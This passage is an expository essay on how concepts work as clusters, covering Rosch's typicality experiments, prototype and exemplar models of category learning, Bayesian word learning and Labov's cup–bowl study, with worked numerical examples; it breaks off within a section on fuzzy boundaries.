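# Concepts as clusters: prototypes, fuzzy boundaries and how machines learn what words mean

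## What does it mean to say that a concept is a cluster?

A concept is the mental representation that someone uses to classify things and reason about them. A person who has the concept of a bird can recognise an unfamiliar bird and will expect it to lay eggs without having seen it do so. According to the cluster account, people learn concepts from examples, and each concept covers a region of similar cases, with typical members near the centre and doubtful ones near the edge. Its older rival, the classical theory, treats a concept as a definition. The cluster account grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy of language in the 1950s and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, and writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up.

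### Words, concepts and categories

The word "bird" expresses a concept, which is in someone's head, and the concept applies to a category, which is the birds themselves. Gregory Murphy's *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter of Noba's online psychology textbook, distinguishes the concept from the category because a person's concept can be wrong about its category. *Categorisation and idealised cognitive models* (Evans and Green, 2006) mentions people who believe that whales are fish. These people have a concept of whales with a false belief attached to it, but their mistake doesn't change which animals are whales.

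One word can also express several concepts. English speakers often use "animal" to mean "mammal", so Rosch left the word out of her main rating study. Two people can share a concept even though each has their own representation of it. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, compare this to two people uttering the same sentence, which produces two utterances of one type.

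### Definitions, and the trouble with games

On the classical theory, most concepts encode conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for belonging to the category. The stock example is "bachelor", which applies to anyone who is unmarried, male and an adult, and to no one else. The theory is attractive because classifying something only requires checking it against a list, and concepts are easy to combine. A British sportsman, for example, is anyone who meets the conditions for being British and those for being a sportsman. Hampton (1991), in *The combination of prototype concepts*, concedes that psychologists who gave up definitions lost this simple logic and at first had nothing to replace it.

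They gave up definitions because few everyday words can be defined as neatly as "bachelor". Suppose we define a dog as a four-legged animal that barks. Some dogs have three legs, and Murphy knew one that stopped barking as she aged, but everybody still considered her a dog. Features that every dog does have, such as blood and breath, don't distinguish dogs from people.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common, and told his readers to look before assuming that there must be something. Not all games involve competition, because patience has only one player. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but involves hardly any skill, and the skill in chess is nothing like the skill in tennis. Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping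 similarities, which he called family resemblance because some relatives may share a nose and others a gait, without any one trait being common to the whole family. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, illustrated the idea with four items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with the next, but no feature belongs to all four.

The example of games casts doubt on the claim that ordinary speakers rely on a definition when they tell games from other things. It doesn't prove that "game" has no definition, and Rosch and Mervis grant that an ingenious philosopher can always invent one. A defender of the classical theory can reply that speakers know the definition without being able to state it. That reply is hard to assess from examples alone, but it has a consequence that experiments can check. If everyone applies the same hidden test, anything that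 passes should be as good a member of the category as anything else that passes.

### Things as points in a space

Similarity is easier to reason about if we represent objects as points in a space. Each dimension of this similarity space is a feature, and an object's features determine its position. The closer two points are, the more similar the objects they represent. A dimension can have many values, like weight or length, or only two, like "has feathers".

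Five yes-or-no features (feathers, wings, laying eggs, flying and singing) give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. If the features were independent, creatures would be spread over all 32, and any way of dividing them up would be about as good as any other. Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, argued that features are correlated in the world people perceive. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur. Creatures with feathers also tend to lay eggs, build nests and fly, so most of the possible combinations are nearly or wholly empty, and creatures are concentrated in a few crowded regions, which are the clusters.

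A concept that fits such a region is useful because it lets people predict features they haven't seen. Someone who glimpses feathers, for example, can guess that the animal lays eggs. Psychologists use cue validity to measure how reliably a single feature indicates a category. They divide the number of times the feature occurs with the category by the total number of times it occurs. If a child has seen forty flying creatures and thirty were birds, the cue validity of flight for birds is 30/40, or 0.75. The cue validity of feathers is 1, because only birds have them.

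The choice of features raises a problem. Rosch at first assumed that features simply existed in the world, but by 1978 she doubted this. Her volunteers had listed "seat" as a feature of chairs, which makes little sense to anyone who does not already know what a chair is. They had also called pianos large, which is true compared with other furniture but not with buildings. If people pick out some features only after they have the category, the feature space partly depends on the concepts it was meant to explain. Rosch came to think that people redefine features to make their categories look tidier, but that the world limits how far they can go. The problem is less serious for birds, because anyone able to perceive feathers and wings will find that they go together.

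### The typicality experiments

Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, tested whether all members of a category are equally good examples of it. She gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 members for each of ten categories, including birds, fruit, furniture and weapons. The students rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. They found the task sensible and their answers agreed. When Rosch split them at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the best-rated item a 1.

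The first of those figures is less impressive than it looks, because averages over a hundred people can be very stable even when the people differ. Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise in San Diego with fifty raters for each category. Robins averaged 2.16 and chickens 4.32, as expected, but the standard deviations were 1.39 and 2.06, a wide spread on a seven-point scale. Their averages correlated with Rosch's at 0.92 or better for clothing, furniture and fruit, but at only 0.71 for birds, the most common textbook example. The San Diego raters judged the dove to be the best example of a bird. People agree that some birds are better examples than others, but they agree less about the exact order.

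Typicality also affects how quickly people judge category membership. Rosch reports that when volunteers mark sentences such as "a robin is a bird" true or false, they say "true" faster for typical members than for less typical ones. In a 1973 experiment, she found that this gap was much larger among ten-year-olds than among adults, and inferred that children learn the typical members first. Uyeda and Mandler describe her 1975 experiments, in which people who had just been given a category's name were quicker to judge that two words belonged to the same category if both named typical members.

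Familiarity explains little of why a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Murphy sees rugs and tables every day but finds only the table a good example of furniture. Rosch and Mervis proposed that typical members share the most with the rest of their category and the least with neighbouring ones. They asked 400 students to list the features of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories, with a minute and a half for each thing. They weighted each feature by the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20, and added up the weights of an item's features to get its family resemblance score. They then ranked the items by this score and compared the ranking with one from the earlier typicality ratings. The correlation ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

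The lists also supported Wittgenstein's view. Four of the six categories had only one feature that applied to all twenty items, and the other two had none. But the five most typical vehicles shared 36 features, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel so sure a common essence exists because, when they hear "fruit", they think of oranges and apples, which share many features.

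The evidence also supported the second half of their proposal. For fifteen pictures of chairs and fifteen of cars, they counted how many features each picture shared with neighbouring categories such as stools or trucks. The more features a picture shared, the less typical people found it, with correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

These correlations cannot show that shared features cause typicality, because participants already have a lifetime's experience of fruit. So Rosch and Mervis made up categories out of letter strings. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string scrambled. No letter occurs in all six strings, but M and Q each occur in five, while J and S each occur in only one. Each letter counts for the number of strings it occurs in, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 and PHMQB scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 +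 4 = 21. Students learned to tell such a category from another that had no letters in common with it. They made the fewest errors on the two central strings, and after practice they classified those in 560 milliseconds on average, against 617 for the next pair out and 692 for the outermost pair. They also judged the central strings the best examples. In a comparison set where every string had the same score, no such differences appeared. This is the best evidence of the group, because the categories were new to the students and only the overlap of letters varied.

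These results suggest that a concept is more than a hidden definition, but they do not show that it has no definition. Armstrong and colleagues found in 1983, as Evans and Green recount, that people rate 2, 4, 6 and 8 as better examples of even numbers than 98 or 10,002, even though "even number" has an exact definition. A concept can therefore have both a definition and examples that people rate as better than others.

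### Scoring a robin, a penguin and a bat

Hampton turned the cluster idea into an explicit rule. A concept is a set of features, each weighted by how much it counts. An object's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. The score determines how typical the object seems, and any object that scores above a threshold belongs to the category. The weights below are invented for illustration, with 7.5 as the threshold.

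| Feature | Weight | Robin | Penguin | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Has wings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lays eggs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flies | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **13** | **13** | **10** | **5** |

The robin scores highest, the penguin second and the bat last. The penguin is a less typical bird than the robin but is no less a bird, because both reach the threshold for membership. Hampton makes the same point about thrushes and ostriches. Typicality and membership are different, though both come from the same score. Whether membership itself can be a matter of degree is a separate question. As Rosch notes, one can say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it would be odd to say this of a robin.

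Which animals count as birds depends heavily on the weights. If we swap the weights for feathers and flight, so that flight counts 5 and feathers 2, the robin still scores 13, but the bat rises to 8 and now counts as a bird, while the penguin falls to 7 and no longer does. The pattern that Rosch and Mervis measured justifies the original weights: all birds have feathers and no other animals do, while some birds cannot fly and many insects can. A learner who had met only flying birds, and no bats or insects, would not have this reason to give feathers more weight than flight.

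Rosch's experiments showed that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. These judgments are consistent with people storing either a summary of the category or a collection of remembered cases. Rosch rejected the idea that the mind keeps a picture of a robin as the prototype of a bird and compares other animals with it.

### Thingspace

Among people who write about AI safety, the best-known version of these ideas is *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's early writers. Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a space with a dimension for every characteristic an object can have, so a particular robin is a single point with coordinates for its mass, volume, colour and even DNA. If we plot all the world's birds so that distance matches the similarity people perceive, robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight groups near the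 centre. Eagles and falcons are close by, penguins and ostriches are further out, and Abraham Lincoln is far from all of them.

Yudkowsky concludes that the clusters came first and people formed the concept "bird" by observing them. This is close to Rosch's original position, before she began to worry about where features come from, though a map based on perceived similarity already depends on a perceiver. Yudkowsky also concludes that a definition is meant to direct a listener to the right cluster. "Feathered flying things" does this even though it is false of penguins, and he considers it nitpicking to object to a definition that works well enough. A commenter replied that mathematics needs an exemption, which seems right, because an exception to a definition of "even number" would be a serious problem.

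Some readers with a background in philosophy have complained that none of this was new. They say that philosophers had worked intensively on vagueness since the middle of the twentieth century and had cluster concepts early on, and that coinages such as "thingspace" mainly cut Yudkowsky's readers off from that literature. They are plainly right that philosophers had the idea first. Wittgenstein's book preceded the post by 55 years, and Epstein (1982), in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, had already made a similar point about the psychologists, citing work by Bertrand Russell from 1923 as well as Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine. Other readers defend "thingspace" as vivid and easy to grasp. Yudkowsky credits "cognitive psychologists" with the idea that categories have a centre and outlying cases, but he names none of them, so someone who reads only the post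 will not learn that anyone had tested it.

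## How is a category learned from examples?

People could learn a category such as birds in at least three ways. They could average all the birds they have seen into one summary. They could remember particular birds and compare new animals with those. Or they could sort birds into a few groups, such as songbirds and waterfowl, and keep a summary of each group. Psychologists have built a mathematical model of each way, and since the 1970s they have argued about which describes people best.

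Typicality ratings cannot settle the argument, so researchers have mostly studied how people learn invented categories of dots, shapes or faces. Hintzman, who in 1986 proposed a model of memory that stores only individual experiences, explains that these tasks let experimenters control how often and how recently someone has seen each example and how similar the examples are, all of which affect learning. Nobody knows these details for a person's lifelong experience of birds.

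### Averaging cases into a prototype

A prototype is a summary of a category's central tendency. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (2024) describes it as having the same structure as a member of the category, with features that are frequent, average or otherwise representative. It does not have to match any real member. The prototype's value can be the mean for a feature such as weight, but the most common value works better for colour. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, point out that people who have seen red and blue things do not behave as if they had seen purple ones.

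Once a learner has a prototype for each category, it can classify a new object by finding the nearest prototype. Suppose a child knows only the weights of three cats (3, 4 and 5 kg) and three dogs (10, 20 and 30 kg). The cat prototype weighs 4 kg and the dog prototype 20 kg. A new animal that weighs 9 kg is 5 kg from the cat prototype and 11 kg from the dog prototype, so the child calls it a cat.

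The classic evidence for prototypes comes from Michael Posner and Steven Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). In experiments of this type, the researcher scatters nine dots at random over a grid to make a prototype, then makes distorted copies by moving each dot a little. Volunteers learn to sort distorted copies of several prototypes into the right groups without seeing the prototypes. They then sort a mixture of the practised patterns, new distorted copies and the prototypes.

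Medin and Schaffer report that, in experiments by Posner and Keele and their successors, people sorted prototypes they had not seen before almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practised on, and better than other new patterns. When several days passed before the test, their performance dropped more on the practised patterns than on the prototypes. A natural inference is that people worked out the average pattern during practice and remembered it longer than the individual patterns.

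### Remembering the cases themselves

Medin and Schaffer showed that both findings have another explanation. On their account, learners store only exemplars, which are remembered individual cases, each with its category label. A new object brings similar exemplars to mind, and the more strongly it resembles the stored members of a category, the more likely the learner is to put it in that category. If the categories are A and B, the probability of choosing A is the object's total similarity to the stored exemplars of A, divided by its total similarity to all the stored exemplars of A and B.

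This rule gives a different answer for the 9 kg animal. If similarity is 1 for two animals of equal weight and is multiplied by 0.37 for each kilogram of difference, the new animal's similarity is 0.37 to the 10 kg dog and practically zero to the heavier dogs. Its similarity to the three cats is about 0.02, 0.01 and 0.003. The probability of calling it a dog is 0.93 because it is very similar to one particular dog, even though its weight is closer to the cats' average than to the dogs'.

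An exemplar rule also predicts good performance on a prototype that learners have never seen. The prototype lies in the middle of the practised patterns, so it closely resembles many of them and rarely resembles anything in another category. To explain the forgetting, Medin and Schaffer suppose that memories become easier to confuse as they fade, which raises the similarity between different patterns. In one of their worked examples, raising the similarity for each mismatched feature from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers predicted accuracy on a practised pattern from about nine in ten to under two thirds, while accuracy on a new, prototype-like pattern falls only to 69%. Accuracy falls further on the practised pattern because it no longer reliably calls up the memory of itself. The dot experiments therefore don't show that anyone stores an average, although they don't rule it out either.

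Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, published in 1986, extends this idea to features that vary continuously. It has three steps, and the first is to measure the distance between the new object *y* and each stored exemplar *x*:

d(y, x) = [Σₖ wₖ |yₖ − xₖ|ʳ]^(1/r)

Here yₖ and xₖ are the two objects' values on feature *k*. The weights wₖ are positive, add up to 1, and represent how much attention the learner pays to each feature. If *r* is 1, the distance is the sum of the weighted differences, like walking distance on a grid of streets. If *r* is 2, it is the straight-line distance.

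The next step turns distance into similarity, which is 1 for identical objects and falls towards zero as they move apart:

s(y, x) = e^(−c·d(y, x))

A large value of *c* makes similarity fall steeply, so that only very close exemplars matter. The last step adds up the similarities to all the exemplars in each category, giving totals S_A and S_B, and turns them into a probability:

P(A | y) = S_A^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ)

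The exponent γ controls how strongly the learner favors the category with the larger total. At zero the learner guesses, and at very high values the learner always picks that category. With γ = 1, the formula is Medin and Schaffer's rule.

Nosofsky notes in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* that combining city-block distance with exponential similarity makes similarities multiply. If one mismatched feature leaves a similarity of 0.3, two leave 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and three leave 0.027, so two objects must match on nearly everything to be highly similar. Medin and Schaffer illustrate the advantage of multiplying with shop mannequins, which resemble people in many ways but which no one takes for people. A single large difference, here that mannequins are not alive, can bring the total close to zero. Under an additive rule, like the one that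 scored the robin and the penguin, a mannequin would still get points for its arms, legs and face.

### Medin and Schaffer's nine cards

Prototype and exemplar models usually make the same predictions, so Medin and Schaffer had to look for a set of examples on which the predictions would differ. One of their experiments used nine cards with geometric figures. Each card had four features, each with two possible values, written as 1 or 0. If 1 stands for red, triangular, large and single, then 1110 is a card with two large red triangles, and 1010 is a card with two large red circles. The meaning of the digits varied between volunteers.

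Category A consisted of 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B consisted of 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. No single feature identifies either category, but in each position most members of A have a 1, so the prototype of A is 1111. The card 1110 differs from this prototype in one feature and 1010 differs in two. A prototype model therefore predicts that 1110 will be easier to learn. Changing how much each feature counts can't make 1010 the easier card, because the two cards differ only in the second feature, where 1110 matches the prototype and 1010 does not. If a learner ignored that feature, the model would predict that the two cards are equally easy.

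The exemplar rule is more likely to call 1010 an A than 1110. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the card 1110 has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy, 0.3 to 1010, and 0.09 to each of the other three members of A, for a total of 1.57. It is also one feature away from two members of B, 1100 and 0110, which contribute 0.3 each. Adding 0.027 for 0000 and 0.008 for 0001 brings its similarity to B to 0.64. The probability of calling it an A is therefore 1.57 / (1.57 + 0.64), or 0.71. The probability is higher for 1010 because it is one feature away from two other members of A and from no members of B.

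| Card | Mismatches with A's prototype | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Probability of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1010 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 1111 (not among the nine) | 0 | 1.29 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The last row shows how an exemplar rule can favour a prototype the learner has never seen. The learner has no stored copy of the card 1111, but it differs from four members of A in just one feature.

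These figures change if the learner gives more attention to some features than others. The first and third features are the best guides to the category, because on each of them four of the five A cards have a 1 and only one of the four B cards does. If the learner gives these two features weights of 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each, and nothing else changes, the probability rises to 0.87 for 1110 and 0.92 for 1010. The learner makes fewer mistakes without having stored anything new, and 1010 still has the higher probability.

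Thirty-two volunteers went through the nine cards up to sixteen times, and the experimenter told them after each answer whether they were right. They made an average of 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, as the exemplar rule predicts. Medin and Schaffer then repeated the experiment with schematic faces that differed in eye height, eye spacing, nose length and mouth height. This time the averages were 5.5 errors on 1110 and 4.2 on 1010, but the difference was statistically reliable only among the 14 of 32 people who learned the categories. In a later phase with the same faces, all 14 responded faster to 1010 than to 1110.

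The result is a problem for any model in which only distance from the prototype matters, but it is narrower than its later influence might suggest. When the volunteers classified the cards and faces again after training, Medin and Schaffer found no reliable difference between 1110 and 1010. Over the whole set of items, an additive model that also allowed for some memory of the practised items matched the order of people's answers in this test nearly as well as the exemplar model. The additive model's correlations were 0.79 for the shapes and 0.89 for the faces, compared with 0.81 and 0.92 for the exemplar model.

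Other researchers used the same nine-item design for the next twenty years, and it became a main source of support for exemplar theories. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda reanalysed thirty sets of results from it in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000). They argued that the design encourages people to memorise, because the categories have little structure and are hard to learn, and there are few enough items to learn by heart. They also found that exemplar models fitted the data better only because those models reproduce people's advantage on items they have practised, and that other models fit equally well when given the same advantage. An important qualitative result that exemplar theory predicts did not appear across the thirty data sets.

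The first of these criticisms seems the most serious. Someone learning what a dog is meets hundreds of dogs that have a lot in common, whereas the participants in these experiments learned nine cards, and those in the same category had little in common. Medin and Schaffer's experiments show that people can classify by remembering cases, but because the design strongly encouraged memorising, the results are weak evidence of how often people do so elsewhere.

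### Exceptions and clusters

Smith and Minda had already tried a more structured design in 1998, with two categories of seven items, each item having six features. One category contained the prototype 000000, five items that differed from it in one feature (such as 100000), and the exception 111101. The other category had the same structure around 111111. Because the exception shares only one feature with its own prototype and five with the opposite one, people who rely on prototypes with equally weighted features will keep getting it wrong, but they can classify it correctly if they remember the individual item.

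People seem to use both prototypes and exemplars, at different times. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Smith and Minda fitted both types of model to each block of 56 trials. Prototype models fit people's choices better for the first five blocks, and exemplar models fit better after that. A plausible explanation is that learners start with the general pattern, then memorize the exceptions once they notice them.

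A model that can form several clusters within a category could explain this change without switching methods. Such a model is a prototype model if each category has a single cluster, and an exemplar model if every object has its own. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) places these models between the two extremes because they usually represent a category by a few groups of objects.

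John Anderson's 1991 rational model forms clusters by Bayesian inference, which weighs each possibility by how likely it was beforehand and how well it explains the observations. Objects arrive one at a time. For each new object, the model calculates the probability that it belongs to each existing cluster or to a new one, and assigns it to the most probable one. Larger clusters have a higher prior probability, which is the probability before the object's features are taken into account. If *n* objects have arrived so far and *p* is the assumed probability that any two objects belong to the same cluster, the prior probability of joining a cluster with *m* members is pm / (1 − p + pn), and the prior probability of starting a new cluster is (1 − p) / (1 − p + pn).

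Suppose a child has met three songbirds, which form one cluster, and a penguin, which forms another. If *p* is 0.5, the prior probabilities for the next bird are 0.6 for the songbird cluster, 0.2 for the penguin cluster and 0.2 for a new one. The next bird is an ostrich. Suppose the probability of its features is 0.01 if it belongs with the songbirds, 0.05 if it belongs with the penguin, and 0.1 if it belongs in a new cluster. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.006, 0.010 and 0.020. The new cluster has the highest value, so the ostrich starts its own. The model treats the word "bird" as one more feature that a cluster can predict, so all three clusters can carry that label.

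SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis presented in 2004, relies more on mistakes to form clusters. When it learns with feedback, it uses the cluster closest to a new object to predict the object's category. If the prediction is right, the centre of that cluster moves a little towards the object. If it is wrong, SUSTAIN creates a new cluster at the object's position. In Smith and Minda's task, most items would gather around the two prototypes. SUSTAIN would at first place the exception 111101 in the wrong category's cluster, then create a separate cluster for it after the error.

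More recent models reproduce the same sequence in other ways. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) presents a system that misclassifies the exceptions at first, improves little early in training, and later gets them right. It matches the general pattern but not the exact numbers. *Cobweb* (2024) describes a model that organises what it learns in a hierarchy and can behave like a prototype model or an exemplar model. This flexibility makes human behaviour easier to fit, but it also makes the models harder to refute. To be tested fairly, they have to predict in advance when a learner will form a new cluster.

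People may also differ from each other in ways that a group average would hide. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* reports an experiment in which volunteers practised remembering which animal had appeared with which scene, a task that should favour memory for single cases. When the volunteers later classified new animals, a prototype model best fit 41 of the 71 and an exemplar model only 14, although the researchers had expected exemplar models to do well. For 15 others, neither model did reliably better than chance.

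### Photographs instead of shapes

All of these experiments used stimuli with a few features that the experimenters chose. Under such conditions, a clear strength of exemplar models is that they can represent a boundary of almost any shape. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* describes a 1995 study by McKinley and Nosofsky in which five people learned to sort circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. The boundary between the two categories was highly irregular, but with enough training people learned it, and an exemplar model fitted their choices better than its rivals.

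In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) asked whether exemplar models keep their advantage with ordinary photographs. They used 10,000 small pictures from ten categories: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. About 2,570 people each sorted 200 pictures, giving 511,400 judgments, about fifty per picture. Most pictures were easy to sort, but people disagreed about some because of the low resolution, and these are the most useful for comparing models. People most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and cars with trucks.

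Models of similarity represent each picture as a point in a space, but nobody knows which features people use for photographs. Battleday and colleagues therefore took features from computer vision: raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, and the internal representations of three neural networks. Other researchers had trained two of these networks to name the objects in pictures, and these two turned each picture into a list of 456 or 1,024 numbers. Battleday and colleagues then compared prototype and exemplar models in the space defined by each set of features.

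The choice of feature space affected the predictions far more than the choice of model. Every model predicted people's answers fairly well with features from the two networks trained to name objects, and poorly with the rest. In the same space, the better prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model, although they compared each picture with only ten averages instead of a thousand stored pictures per category. In the best space, the leading prototype model was 2% better than the exemplar model at predicting people's second most common answer.

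The prototype models that did well were more elaborate than a simple average. They could give some dimensions more weight than others, and the most flexible had separate weights for each category, which allows for categories whose members vary a lot in one respect and very little in another. Battleday and colleagues did not give the exemplar model separate weights for each category, because that would have required too much computation, so the comparison may slightly favour prototypes. In their preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), they concluded that prototypes outperform exemplars. In the published paper, they claim only that the two perform comparably, which fits the evidence better.

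The features may also have favored prototype models. A network that learns to name objects learns to arrange its representations so that simple, flat boundaries separate the categories, and prototype models draw such boundaries best. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models when the features were raw pixels or edges, which no one had designed to separate the categories. However, both models predicted people's behavior poorly with those features, so the tie there is weaker evidence.

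Their simulations suggest a more general reason to expect a tie. With complicated categories and only a few dimensions, exemplar models gained an advantage as the number of training examples grew. With many dimensions, both types of model did equally well once they had enough examples, because there are many more ways to separate two groups with a flat boundary. So exemplar models may have done better in the laboratory partly because experimenters used stimuli with two or four features. If photographs need hundreds, what people store may matter less than how they came to represent the pictures in such a useful space. None of the models explains that step, since they all start from a space that someone has supplied.

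### Learning a word from one Dalmatian, or three

The models described so far need many examples, usually from two or more categories, and feedback on wrong answers. Children often learn a word from much less. Someone points at a Dalmatian called Max and says "dog", and the child has to work out what else the word covers. It could mean Max alone, Dalmatians, all dogs or all animals, and Max fits all of these meanings. The child can make a reasonable guess without being told that cats are not dogs.

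Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, noticed that more examples can change a learner's guess about a word's meaning even when they rule out none of the possible meanings. Suppose an adult uses an unfamiliar word, "fep", for one Dalmatian. Most people will think it means "dog". If the adult then calls two more Dalmatians feps, "Dalmatian" becomes the better guess, although three Dalmatians are just as consistent with "dog" as one was. If the word meant any dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three to be Dalmatians.

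A learner who only ruled out impossible meanings would not show this change, because the second and third Dalmatians rule out nothing new. Neither would a learner who tracked which features occur with the word, because the features of dogs and of Dalmatians have both been present every time. A learner who added up similarities to stored exemplars would change in the opposite direction. A poodle's total similarity to three Dalmatians is about three times its similarity to one, so this learner should become more willing to call a poodle a fep.

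Xu and Tenenbaum's model considers a set of candidate meanings, each of which picks out a set of things. Every candidate *h* has a prior probability, p(h), which says how plausible it is as a word's meaning before any examples arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the examples *X* if *h* is correct, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To get the likelihood, the model assumes that the examples are a random sample from everything the word applies to. If the word applies to 50 things, the chance of drawing a particular one is 1/50, and the chance of drawing a particular series of *n* examples is (1/50)ⁿ. In general:

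p(X | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

A meaning that does not cover all the examples has a likelihood of zero. Among meanings that do, Xu and Tenenbaum's size principle favours smaller categories, and this preference grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Imagine a small world with 10 Dalmatians, 50 dogs (including the Dalmatians) and 500 animals (including the dogs). People tend to name things at a middle level of generality, so we give "dog" a prior probability of 0.8, and "Dalmatian" and "animal" 0.1 each. After one Dalmatian, "Dalmatian" scores 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01, "dog" scores 0.8 × 1/50 = 0.016, and "animal" scores 0.1 × 1/500 = 0.0002. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives the probabilities in the fourth column below. For three examples, we cube the fractions before multiplying by the priors.

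| Meaning | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians | After three dogs of different breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Dog | 50 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.9999 |
| Animal | 500 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of the meanings that include poodles, "dog" and "animal". The total is 0.62 after one Dalmatian and 0.06 after three. It falls because the likelihood of "dog" is five times smaller than that of "Dalmatian" after one example but 125 times smaller after three, which outweighs the higher prior of "dog".

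Xu and Tenenbaum tested the prediction on 22 students from MIT and Stanford. The students saw one or three photographs of animals, vegetables or vehicles that a puppet called by a made-up name, and then picked other things with that name from 24 pictures. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 76% of the other items from the same middle-level category, here other breeds of dog. After three examples of the same narrow type, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of them. After three examples of different types, such as three breeds of dog, they chose 91%. After three examples from a broader category, such as a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they chose 87% of the remaining animals, vegetables or vehicles, compared with 9% after a single example. Xu and Tenenbaum report a similar pattern in children aged three and four, who played the game with real toys.

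The drop from 76% to 16% is strong evidence that people consider how the examples could have come about, because the simpler accounts predict no drop. The model's more detailed predictions are less independent of the data, because its candidate meanings came from the same students' judgments. Xu and Tenenbaum asked the students how similar the objects were, and told them to judge by whatever had mattered to them in the word game. A computer then grouped the objects into a tree, in which each branch was a possible meaning. The model therefore starts with clusters the learner already has, and explains how a few examples attach a word to one of them.

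A learner has to start by treating some sets of objects as more probable meanings than others. If every possible set had the same prior probability, the size principle would always favour the smallest set that fits the examples. After three Dalmatians, that set would contain only those three dogs, and the word would never apply to anything new. The size principle also assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the things the word applies to. If a parent names each of the family's three Dalmatians in turn, the examples are all Dalmatians because those are the dogs the family owns, and a child who understands this has no reason to narrow the word's meaning.

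In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, each candidate meaning has a sharp boundary, so it either includes poodles or does not. The probability of 0.62 for the poodle measures the learner's uncertainty about which meaning is correct. People can therefore hesitate over an unfamiliar case even when the category they are learning has a sharp boundary.

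## Are the boundaries of concepts really fuzzy?

People can hesitate over a word with a sharp boundary, as with the poodle and "fep", so hesitation alone is weak evidence that a category's boundary is fuzzy. Writers on concepts have often confused hesitation with typicality and with graded membership (belonging to a category to a degree).

Typicality, graded membership, uncertainty and disagreement are distinct. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, though both are fully birds. Membership would be graded if a tomato were a fruit only to some extent, and a person could be quite certain that this was so. Uncertainty depends on what the speaker knows. People who have never heard of euglena, a single-celled organism, can't say whether it is an animal, however sharp the boundary of "animal" may be. Two speakers can also disagree without either being unsure, if each draws a sharp line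 in a different place.

### Cups, bowls and bookends

The linguist William Labov studied the boundary between "cup" and "bowl" in *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973). He showed people drawings of cup-like containers, some much wider than they were deep, and asked what each one was. Nearly everyone called the narrowest a cup. As the containers got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no width at which everybody switched. People were also more likely to say "bowl" when they imagined the container full of mashed potatoes than when they imagined someone drinking coffee from it.

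Labov turned this pattern into a rule. If the width of a container is 1 + r times its depth, speakers always call it a cup as long as r is below some limit b. Between b and a higher limit t, the probability that they call it a cup falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, following the formula (t − r) / (t − b). If b were 0.5 and t were 1.5, a container twice as wide as it is deep (r = 1) would be called a cup with probability 0.5. Features such as a handle, or use for hot drinks, raise b, so a wide container with a handle can still be a clear case of a cup.

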